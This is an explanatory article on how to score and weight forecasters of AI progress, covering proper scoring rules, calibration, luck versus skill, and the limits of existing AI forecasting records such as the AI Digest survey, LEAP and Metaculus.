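# Weighting forecasters of AI by their track record when shocks and gaming distort it

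## What a forecasting track record is and how it is scored

A forecasting track record is a forecaster's scores on every counted question whose outcome is known. The forecaster may be a person, a group or an AI system, and the questions can be about anything from elections to rainfall. People consult track records when the available forecasts conflict, as forecasts about AI usually do.

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting surveys and tournaments, asked its panel when an AI model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median answer was 2030 among AI experts, 2037 among the public and 2028 among superforecasters, who are people picked for top accuracy in earlier tournaments (mostly on geopolitics). *The Longitudinal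 Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts in earlier rounds came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, forecasts a different milestone, an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. In the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one author gives a 60% chance of reaching this milestone by January 2030 if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The two milestones differ, so the forecasts do not directly contradict each other. But an official planning for 2030 still has to decide how much weight to give each forecast. A common approach is to favor forecasters who have been right before, which requires defining what "right"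 means for a probability.

### Questions, outcomes and calibration

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, for example a 70% chance that an AI system will pass a named test before a named date. Metaculus, an online platform that collects forecasts from thousands of people, accepts only questions that readers could settle in the same way before and after the event. Its administrators resolve a question by deciding its outcome, and the forecasts on it are then scored. Metaculus leaves a question unscored if it marks it "ambiguous" because nobody can establish what happened, or annuls it because one of its key assumptions failed.

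A single outcome cannot show that a 70% forecast was wrong, but many forecasts together can be checked for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) gives the example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it snows on 90% of the days they gave a 90% chance of snow.

Calibration is a weak standard by itself. Suppose ten of twenty questions resolve yes. One forecaster answers 50% every time. Another answers 80% on ten questions, of which eight resolve yes, and 20% on the other ten, of which two do. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second is useful. The first forecaster's answers lack sharpness, the term Gneiting and Raftery (2005) use in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* for how concentrated forecasts are. A good score has to reflect both calibration and sharpness.

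### Scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. One simple rule, which scores forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened, rewards exaggeration. Under this rule, an 80% forecast of an event that occurs scores 0.8. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates the problem with a die, which has about a 17% chance of landing on six. A forecaster who says 17% scores 0.72 on average, while one who says 5% scores 0.80. Scoring by the absolute gap between forecast and outcome creates the same incentive, because the gap is one minus this score. Forecasters then do best by claiming certainty whenever they believe an event is more likely than not.

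A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true belief, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score. An improper rule can reward exaggeration, so a track record scored with one may partly reflect how willing a forecaster was to exaggerate.

Two proper rules are in common use. The Brier score on a yes/no question is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so the first forecaster in the twenty-question example averages 0.25. The second averages 0.16. Aldous (2019) points out in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* that many tournaments publish twice the squared error, so anyone combining records from several sources should check the scale.

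The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Its maximum is 0, and higher is better. It penalizes a failed confident forecast far more than the Brier score does. By Metaculus's figures, moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by 0.009 if the event occurs and lowers it by 2.3 if it does not. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity, so Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%.

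The log and Brier scores also treat rare events differently. Suppose an event has a 1% chance and a forecaster says 0.1%. In expectation, the log score penalizes that error about as much as giving a fair coin a 58% chance of heads, while the Brier score penalizes the coin error about eighty times as heavily as the rare-event error. Metaculus says it chose log scores because of this sensitivity below 10% and above 90%. The choice matters for AI because some of the most contested forecasts concern developments that many people give a probability in the low single digits.

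### One question scored in full

Suppose a crowd gives an AI milestone a 10% chance of happening by the end of the year and one forecaster gives it 70%.

| | Crowd (10%) | Forecaster (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if it happens | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Brier score if it does not | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Log score if it happens | −2.30 | −0.36 |
| Log score if it does not | −0.11 | −1.20 |

When the milestone arrives, the crowd's 10% forecast gets a Brier score of (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 and the forecaster's 70% gets (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, so the forecaster does better by 0.72. In log scores the forecaster's advantage is ln 0.7 − ln 0.1 = ln 7, or about 1.95. Had the milestone not arrived, the forecaster would have done worse than the crowd by 0.48 in Brier score and by ln 3, about 1.10, in log score. Anyone who believed the true chance was above 40% would therefore have expected a better Brier score from forecasting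 70% than from matching the crowd. For the log score, the threshold is about 36%.

These gains are relative scores, which compare a forecast with other people's forecasts or a market price on the same question. Raw scores mislead because questions differ in difficulty. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record of predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow is unimpressive. Gneiting and Raftery accept direct comparison only between forecasters who faced exactly the same questions. Metaculus's "peer score" is the average difference between one person's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. If every other participant had said 10%, the forecaster in the table would earn about +195.

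Subtracting other people's scores keeps a rule proper, because a forecaster's own statement cannot change their scores. Dividing by a benchmark score is riskier. Weather forecasters often express skill as a fraction of the possible improvement over a reference forecast. Gneiting and Raftery show that such ratios are generally improper, although with the Brier score the benefit of misreporting one's forecast fades as the number of independent questions grows.

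The crowd's 10% is an aggregate, a single forecast made by combining several. Metaculus, for example, publishes the median of its users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. Aggregates are hard to beat, partly because averaging forecasts improves on their mean Brier score. Averaging the crowd's 10% with the forecaster's 70% gives 40%, which scores 0.36 if the event happens, while the two forecasts have a mean score of 0.45. If the event does not happen, the scores are 0.16 and 0.25. Either way, the averaged forecast scores better by 0.09, the variance of the two forecasts. So a person who copies the crowd will outscore most of its members, and Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast at the start of many tournament questions to prevent copying.

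### Unpredictability, error and chance

The forecaster who said 70% looks far better than the crowd after this one question. To judge how much of the gap is skill, write p for the event's true probability and q for the stated one. With probability p the event happens and the Brier score is (1 − q)²; otherwise it is q². Aldous multiplies out the average:

E[score] = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

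The term p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the event is. It is largest, at 0.25, for a coin toss and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. No forecaster can reduce it, and it is the same for everyone who answers the question. The term (q − p)² is the forecaster's error, the only part of the score that depends on skill. A forecaster's actual score also depends on chance, the difference between how the event turned out and how such events turn out on average.

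Suppose the milestone's true probability was 40%. Its unpredictability is then 0.24. The crowd was 30 points too low and the forecaster 30 points too high, so they were equally bad, each with an error term of 0.09 and an expected score of 0.33. When the milestone arrived, chance raised the crowd's score by 0.48 and lowered the forecaster's by 0.24, so the whole gap of 0.72 was luck.

Skill has a small effect on scores compared with luck. Aldous simulates a tournament of 100 questions with true probabilities spread from 5% to 95%. A contestant who always states the true probability still totals 16.75 on average, and being ten percentage points off on every question adds only 1. One lucky call against the crowd can be worth 0.72, enough to offset nearly three-quarters of that penalty. The size of the chance part also depends on the forecasts themselves. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*,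 calculates its variance as (2q − 1)²p(1 − p), where q is the forecast and p is the true probability. This is zero for a forecast of 50% and grows as forecasts move towards 0 or 100%, so bold forecasters have noisier records than cautious ones, whatever their skill.

The true probability p is never known, but the formula can still be used to compare two people who answer the same questions. The unpredictability terms cancel, so the expected gap between their average scores equals the gap between their average squared errors. In the long run, score differences therefore show who estimates probabilities better. Aldous makes this point, and *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) repeats it. The differences don't show how good either person is in absolute terms. Aldous also warns that a valid significance test for the difference is complicated, because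 the same events decide both people's scores and the chance parts of those scores are highly correlated.

### Why past accuracy is an attractive weight

If forecasters who made small errors on past questions tend to make small errors on future ones, their forecasts deserve more weight. The choice of weights can change the combined forecast considerably. If one forecaster gives 10% and another gives 70%, equal weights produce 40%, tripling the weight on the 70% forecast produces 55%, and tripling the weight on the 10% forecast produces 25%.

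Evidence that weighting can help comes from geopolitical forecasting. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* describes an experiment in which organisers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to prediction markets, where they traded on outcomes, or to polls, where they stated probabilities. The two groups forecast 261 events over two seasons. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the polls. But polls of people working in teams were more accurate than the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with better records, and recalibrated the result. Weighting by past accuracy was only one of these adjustments, so the result doesn't show how much it helped on its own.

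The researchers who identified the superforecasters picked out each year's top performers, which assumes that a high finish is strong evidence of ability. Aldous uses simulations to question that assumption. The researchers respond that their picks stayed accurate for another two years, across hundreds of questions.

AI systems are now candidates for this kind of weight too. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several forecasting bots were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. A bot can appear on the benchmark's preliminary leaderboard after 225 resolved questions, which typically takes about ten days. The questions come from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia, so the record is long but is weak evidence of how well the bot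 forecasts AI.

Weighting forecasters by past accuracy works only if their records contain enough questions to distinguish skill from luck, the questions resolve independently, and nobody can manipulate the scores. Questions about AI make all three conditions hard to meet. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) drew on 199 geopolitical events over two years. The tournament in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* had 38 resolved questions by mid-2025, about three years after its 169 participants began forecasting, and AI was only one of its subjects. Its AI questions were also correlated. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, language models beat expectations on three benchmarks, so a single optimistic hunch about them would have improved a forecaster's score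 three times. The people whose work is being forecast can also often influence the outcome. When the institute's panel began forecasting in April 2026, the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success took a human expert 1.5 hours. Within three weeks, the testing group METR had measured a preview of one Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Anthropic chose when to release that model, and its staff could have known roughly what to expect. Forecasters with no inside knowledge can distort a record too, since a prize for first place gives anyone trailing near the end a reason to state bolder probabilities than they believe.

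## Choosing which AI forecasts count towards the record

Averaging a forecaster's scores requires deciding which forecasts to include. Metaculus had to defend such a decision when a critic calculated that its users' combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.237 on yes/no questions about AI, barely better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50%. The critic had counted only some of the platform's AI questions, and the score on all 64 that had resolved was 0.207.

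People assembling a record have to decide which claims are precise enough to score, who settles the outcomes, how to treat unanswered questions, which date's forecast to use, and whether to accept forecasts that someone selected for publicity.

### Claims precise enough to score

To be scored, a forecast needs a defined event or quantity, a deadline and a probability, and famous predictions about AI often lack at least one of these. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training them. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a site that grades well-known predictions, counts his forecast as a miss because the number of US radiologists grew by 17.3% from 2014 to 2023. But Hinton's claim was about whether software would do the job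 better, and a headcount measures demand for radiologists. A grader who compared diagnostic accuracy might reach a different verdict. Hinton also gave no probability, so his forecast can't be given a Brier score.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, comes closer. It publishes about ten predictions a year and aims to give each one a named event, a threshold and a deadline. Some fall short, such as an open prediction for 2027 that reads, in full, "AGI 2027." The report rated a 2018 prediction that deep learning would "dominate the discussion" as partly right, but added that it was unclear how to evaluate it.

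The authors have graded 69 of their predictions, counting 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Their hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The rate is hard to interpret because they attach no probabilities to their predictions. It would be excellent if the events had a 10% chance on average and poor if they had a 70% chance. The authors say a coin toss is the wrong benchmark because most of their calls were unlikely events. They are probably right, but their record does not include other people's estimates of the chances at the time.

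Forecasts of quantities need a range as well as a best guess, and a fixed way of measuring the result. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which people predicted the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The survey counted only scores from a single attempt at each problem, so it excluded the 71.7% that OpenAI reported for o3, which came from the best of five attempts.

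A precise question may still measure little if it depends on only a few test problems. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey, included a question about the hard section of the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out below the post that the problem set had 15 problems. The median expert had therefore expected about two correct solutions, and the model produced five.

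The scoring rule can also change what a question means. In one LEAP question, panelists estimated what share of the panel would later say that AI progress had best matched each of several scenarios. The institute first reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, but changed the wording after a reader of *Introducing LEAP* (2025) objected that nobody had asked for probabilities. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. If the score depends on squared error, the panelist's best answer is 35%, the average of the two shares weighted by their chances. If it depends on absolute error, the best answer is 20%, the share expected in the likelier case, so neither rule leads the panelist to report the 25% probability of rapid progress.

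### The 2025 AI Digest survey

The survey that Binksmith and colleagues describe avoided most of these problems. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran it with the AI Futures Project, and 421 people forecast eleven outcomes for the end of 2025. Five were about benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), four about the risk levels that OpenAI reports for its models, one about revenue and one about public concern. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and they were not typical of the public. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans.

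Respondents could give each numerical forecast a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. The last column gives the share of these ranges that contained it.

| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research engineering (1 = strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
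| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, operating a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity risk level rises to medium | Low | 60% | Yes | |
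| Its chemical, biological and nuclear risk level rises to high | Medium | 30% | Yes | |
| Its persuasion risk level rises to high | Medium | 40% | Unresolved | |
| Its model autonomy risk level rises to medium | Low | 65% | Yes | |

The median forecasts were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, somewhat high on SWE-bench Verified and 20 points low on Cybench. On revenue, the median was about half the outcome. Part of that error came from the organizers' starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would give at most $19.2 billion from the corrected figure, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

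Across the seven numerical questions, about 77% of the ranges contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. This is weaker evidence of calibration than it looks, because the 906 ranges cover only seven outcomes.

The median forecasts on the three risk questions that resolved have Brier scores of 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12. Their average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. In May 2025 the organizers expected to leave the chemical and biological question unresolved because OpenAI had changed its risk categories. Without that question, the average would have been 0.14.

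Epoch AI also compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The later group had a slightly better average score on the benchmark questions (0.059 against −0.014, with individual scores from about −6 to 2), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). The survey therefore gives no reason to favor either group's long-term view. It is also a limited test of those views, because two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about human-level AI if one of them thinks benchmarks are weak evidence about real work.

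The organizers repeated the exercise for 2026 and added questions about how much AI speeds up people's work. The survey closed on January 25, 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The forecasts cover all of 2026, and no results were out by early December.

### Who decides the outcomes

The State of AI Report grades its own predictions, and its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives a reason for every verdict. The reasons show where the grading was generous. In 2021 the report predicted that a small model would match the best accuracy on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, with a tenth of the leading model's parameters. It recorded a hit when a model reached 89.53%, against the leader's 90.88%, with about a fifth of the parameters. It also recorded a hit for a prediction that a large AI company would acquire a chip company, after broadening "acquires"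 to "acquires or builds", although its own rules forbid editing a published prediction.

Two of the partial hits are just as doubtful. The authors gave half credit to a prediction that opposition to data centers would sway certain US elections in 2026, before those elections had taken place, and to another with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time." Regrading these four predictions as misses would lower the 57% rate to 53%. Readers can make this small correction themselves only because the authors publish their reasons. The authors were stricter with a 2018 prediction about chips and the US–China trade war, which they counted as a miss although it came true a few years later.

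Self-grading is a milder problem in the AI Digest survey, where most questions resolve to a published number. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project made the resolution decisions and chose the scoring method, and so stayed anonymous on the leaderboard. Some of Lifland's colleagues competed under their own names, and one of them, Jonas Vollmer, finished 10th of 413. Published numbers still leave some room for judgment. For FrontierMath, later respondents saw a starting figure of about 24%, which came from OpenAI's own test of o3. The outcome came from Epoch AI's tests, which often give lower scores. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was 18.7%.

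Some forecasters let others judge whether their forecasts came true. In Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, the researcher Ajeya Cotra listed five tasks and was about 80% confident, for each one, that AI systems would be able to do it by the end of 2026. One was organizing a birthday party for about 20 guests. Where direct testing is impractical, Cotra will rely on the judgment of friends who know current AI well. This is better than judging alone, but friends may share the forecaster's assumptions about what counts as success. AI Forecast Ledger has two AI models check its verdicts blind. One LEAP question is whether more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, so the panelists will decide that outcome themselves.

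When forecasters grade themselves, the user of a record can score the doubtful cases once as correct and once as incorrect. If a forecaster's ranking changes, the ranking depends on the grader's judgment and should not carry much weight.

### Unanswered questions and unfinished ones

Few people answer every question. In the AI Digest survey, 380 of the 421 respondents forecast RE-Bench, but only 317 forecast revenue, the question on which the group did worst. Some people skip questions on purpose. One entrant in an Astral Codex Ten contest reported skipping eight, partly because they did not expect to beat the crowd on them, and hoped the organizers would fill the gaps with the crowd's forecasts.

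Suppose the crowd gives one event a 5% chance and another a 40% chance. The first does not happen and the second does. One contestant copies the crowd's 5% on the first question and skips the second. Another answers 5% and 60%.

| Treatment of the skipped question | Contestant who skipped | Contestant who answered both |
|---|---|---|
| Average only the answered questions | 0.003 | 0.081 |
| Fill the gap with 50% | 0.126 | 0.081 |
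| Fill the gap with the crowd's forecast | 0.181 | 0.081 |

These are Brier scores, so lower is better. Averaging only the answered questions makes the forecaster who skipped the hard question look nearly perfect. Filling gaps with 50% would penalize someone for skipping an easy question, where the crowd's 5% would have scored far better. Filling them with the crowd's forecast is fairest, provided it was made at the same time as everyone else's. The forecaster who skipped then gets a relative score of zero, which is right for someone who added nothing to the crowd's forecast. This method also stops someone who answers only one question and gets lucky from topping the table, because that one gain is averaged over all the questions.

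Missing answers will complicate LEAP's record. Karger and colleagues launched the panel in June 2025, and 339 experts took part in its first three waves, but some missed individual waves. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts. In total, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both the first wave and the eighth, which ran in spring 2026. Two panelists' records may therefore cover different questions, and a fair comparison needs the ones that both answered. Most of LEAP's superforecasters earned that label by finishing in the top 2% in a year of a geopolitical tournament funded by the US intelligence community, so the label should not count as a record on AI.

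Some forecasts also lack a clear outcome to score. In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of AI questions from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. Prieto (2023) found in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* that 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Prieto scored Metaculus's aggregate with a log score on which 0 means no better than spreading probability evenly over the possible range. The aggregate averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 on all the site's questions about quantities. It underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Most of the questions came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so these results describe forecasting in an earlier period.

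Counting questions as soon as they resolve biases the record. A question about whether AI will pass a test by 2030 can resolve yes on any day before the deadline, but it can usually resolve no only at the deadline. A record tallied before every deadline has passed therefore contains too many early successes, which favors forecasters who expected fast progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, tallied forecasts in October 2026, when many had not yet come due. As a LEAP panelist, Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was certainly too low because it had already reached 94% in September. Todd had also predicted $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, and it was too early to say that this was too high. Todd's conclusion may well hold, because several of the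 misses were very large. Still, it is safer to count every question only on its scheduled date, including those that resolved early.

### Which date's forecast counts

The AI Digest survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. In December, OpenAI announced o3, which scored about 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was below o3's score among people who had answered before the announcement, and above the actual result of 40.7% among those who answered later.

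People who answered before and after the announcement had different information, so a single ranking is misleading. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project finished 41st of 413 overall but 8th among the 138 people who answered before the announcement. Cotra answered a week before it and still finished third overall. Cotra's revenue forecast of $17 billion was far too low, but the median respondent made almost the same mistake.

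When forecasters can revise their answers, the scorer has to choose one version or combine them. Prieto used Metaculus's aggregate when each question closed, which ignores its earlier accuracy. Metaculus's analysis of its AI questions weights each version by how long it stood. Suppose someone gives an event a 10% chance for nine months and 90% for the last three, and the event happens. The closing forecast has a Brier score of 0.01, where lower is better. The time-weighted score is 0.75 × 0.81 + 0.25 × 0.01, or 0.61. Time weighting rewards people who see a development coming early, but the average starts at each person's first forecast, so someone who joins for the last three months at 90% scores 0.01 and avoids the period when the question was hard. Comparing each person with the crowd on the same days removes most of this advantage.

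The record should keep each original forecast with its date and count any revision as a separate forecast, since it was made with more information. In early 2026 Cotra predicted that by the end of the year an AI model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. Cotra revisited the forecast about a month later in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. LEAP will face the same issue with its question about AI's impact by 2040, on a scale from 1 to 10. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that among superforecasters who answered twice, the average expected level rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, so the two answers will deserve different scores whatever happens by 2040.

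### Forecasts selected for publicity

A forecaster with no skill who gives 50% to each of twenty events will usually see about ten of them happen, and can appear to have foreseen everything by mentioning only those ten. A record is therefore worthless if its forecasts were selected after the outcomes were known. Selecting them beforehand is acceptable, but the record then shows only how the forecaster does on subjects where they felt confident enough to speak.

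Lists of forecasts selected by other people can also mislead. AI Forecast Ledger logs what it calls the "loudest" public predictions. By September 2026, five of its eleven had settled and one had come true, a prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Bold claims attract attention partly because they are unlikely, so a 20% success rate among them is not surprising. That rate is almost no evidence of the forecasters' skill, and the list has only about one claim from each of them.

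Todd's review includes embarrassing forecasts, such as a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026, and Todd calls the estimate "woefully off". Including such misses makes the review more believable, but a reader would need Todd's full set of LEAP answers to check that the examples are representative. The State of AI Report publishes all its predictions before the outcomes are known. The AI Digest leaderboard names only people who agreed to be named but ranks them against everyone else, so the missing names do not distort the ranks.

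### What the records offer

| Record | Questions | Horizon | Who graded | What it shows about individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, 2025 | 11, of which 10 resolved | About a year | Organizers | A rank for each respondent; names for those who agreed |
| AI Digest survey, 2026 | No results yet | End of 2026 | No results yet | Nothing yet |
| Metaculus AI tournament | 111, of which 69 resolved by June 2023 | 6 months to over 6 years | Metaculus | Nothing in Prieto's analysis, which scores the aggregate |
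| State of AI Report | 78, of which 69 graded | About a year | Its authors | One team's hit rate, without probabilities |
| LEAP | New questions in each wave | Under a year to several decades | Forecasting Research Institute; panelists on one question | No individual scores yet |
| AI Forecast Ledger | 11, of which 5 settled | Up to a decade or more | The site, with two AI models checking | About one claim per person |

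The Forecasting Research Institute says it looks forward to identifying LEAP's most accurate panelists, but its report on the eighth wave gives only group results. Metaculus keeps scores for individual users. Its analysis of the 64 resolved yes/no questions on AI covered 10,497 forecasts by 2,052 people, or about five each, counting revisions.

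## How many resolved questions it takes to tell skill from luck

In Metaculus's analysis of its AI questions, people made an average of five forecasts each, which is too few to show who forecasts AI well. The number needed depends mostly on how much the forecasters differ in skill. A few dozen questions can be enough to identify a very bad forecaster, but telling two good ones apart can take thousands.

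### A minimum sample size

Suppose every question is a coin toss, so the true probability is always 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% each time and always gets a Brier score of 0.25. Another forecaster misses by s on every question, too high or too low at random, so if s is 0.1, they say 40% or 60%.

This forecaster's error term is s², so on average they score s² worse per question than the perfect forecaster. The gap on a single question is s² − s when the outcome falls on the side they leaned towards and s² + s when it falls on the other, so its standard deviation is s. For s = 0.1, the average gap is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.1, ten times as large.

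Over n questions the expected loss adds up to ns². The swings partly cancel, so their standard deviation grows only to s√n, and the expected loss equals s√n standard deviations. A common standard is a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. Such a test finds a difference only 5% of the time when none exists, and detects a real one 80% of the time. Meeting both conditions takes an expected loss of 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard deviations, so

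n = (2.487 / s)² ≈ 6.2 / s²

| Error s | Forecasts on a coin toss | Average Brier loss per question | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 20% or 80% | 0.09 | 69 |
| 0.20 | 30% or 70% | 0.04 | 155 |
| 0.10 | 40% or 60% | 0.01 | 620 |
| 0.05 | 45% or 55% | 0.0025 | 2,500 |

Halving the error quadruples the number of questions needed. For any score, that number is about 6.2 × (σ/d)², where d is the average gap in score per question and σ is the gap's standard deviation.

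The model is simple, and changing its assumptions can change the answer a lot. No real forecaster is perfect, so the comparison is usually with another person or a crowd. If two forecasters have errors of a and b in independent directions, the number of questions needed is 6.2 × (a² + b²) / (a² − b²)². For errors of 0.20 and 0.15, that is about 1,260. But if both always err on the same side, for example by saying 70% and 65% when the true probability is 50%, their forecasts differ by only five points. Luck then affects the gap between their scores much less, and about 50 questions are enough. Forecasters of AI read much of the same news and often err in the same direction, which would reduce the number of questions needed if the questions were independent.

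The 50% assumption increases the required sample size. When the true probability is p, the gap's standard deviation is 2s√(p(1 − p)), which shrinks as p moves away from 50%. But errors on unlikely events are usually small in absolute terms, so detecting them still takes many questions. Suppose a crowd gives a 1% chance to each of a series of events whose true chance is 5%, and one forecaster correctly says 5%. Showing that the forecaster is better takes about 730 questions with the Brier score and about 470 with the log score.

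The count also assumes that the questions resolve independently. Questions about AI often don't, so the figures refer to the effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would carry as much information as the correlated ones in the record. The test covers one comparison chosen in advance, so finding the best of many forecasters requires a stricter test and a longer record.

The same formula gives the smallest error that existing AI records can reliably detect. If the 38 resolved questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were all independent, that error would be about 0.40, the equivalent of saying 10% or 90% about a coin toss. For someone who answered all 64 of Metaculus's resolved yes/no questions on AI, it would be 0.31. With fewer than 25 yes/no questions, the test cannot reliably detect even someone who claims certainty about every coin toss. Questions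 about quantities give more information than yes/no questions, so a survey such as AI Digest's can detect somewhat smaller errors than its question count suggests.

### Why the winner is often not the best forecaster

Aldous simulated 100-question tournaments in which each contestant stated the true probability plus or minus their own typical error. A contestant whose error was 0.05 smaller than a rival's scored better about three times in four. With an advantage of 0.10, the better contestant won about nine times in ten, and with 0.15, more than 19 times in 20. The coin-toss model gives nearly the same answer. With errors of 0.15 and 0.20, the expected gap in score over 100 questions is 1.75 and its standard deviation is 2.5, so the better forecaster wins 76% of the time.

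In Aldous's simulated field of 300 forecasters, with errors spread evenly from 0 to 0.3, the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the few most accurate never won. In most sports, by contrast, a 76% chance of winning would put the strongest competitors near the top of the final table.

The coin-toss model shows why. Over 100 questions a perfect forecaster scores exactly 25, with no luck either way. Contestants with an error of 0.1 expect to score 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, so each has roughly a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. Those with an error of 0.2 expect 29, with a standard deviation of about 2. In a large field a few people will be about three standard deviations luckier than average:

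| Error | Rank in the field of 300 | Expected score | Score with three standard deviations of luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1st | 25 | 25 |
| 0.10 | about 100th | 26 | 23 |
| 0.15 | about 150th | 27.25 | 22.75 |
| 0.20 | about 200th | 29 | 23 |
| 0.30 | 300th | 34 | 25 |

The most accurate contestants give nearly the same answers and get nearly the same score, as if they were one entrant. The less accurate ones differ more, and by chance some of them lean the right way on most questions, so in a short tournament a lucky contestant from the middle of the field beats the best one. The error that gives a lucky contestant the best score is k/(2√n), where k is the number of standard deviations of luck and n is the number of questions. When k is 3, this error falls from 0.15 at 100 questions to 0.03 at 2,500, so a long enough tournament favors the best contestant.

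Aldous notes that the paradox needs some contestants who are almost perfect. When the smallest error in the field was 0.05 or more, the better contestants soon became the likelier winners again, although the winners still came from further down the field than intuition suggests. The simulation also assumes that contestants' errors are independent, while real contestants work from the same evidence and tend to lean the same way. In one variation, half the field always guessed too high and the other half too low. A near-top contestant then usually won if events happened about as often as their true probabilities implied. If events happened more or less often than that, some of the biased contestants did better. The second case resembles AI forecasting, where a year of unexpectedly fast progress can reward everyone who habitually guesses high.

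Metaculus ran a simpler simulation with two forecasters and the log score. One always knew the true probability. The other added random noise to that probability's log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). At the highest noise level, one standard deviation moves a 50% forecast to 73% or 27%. Even this forecaster beat the perfect one in about 8% of 50-question contests. A forecaster with half as much noise, who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average, won about 24% of them. Over 100 questions, a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time. The simulation drew every question independently, so real contests will separate skill from luck less reliably.

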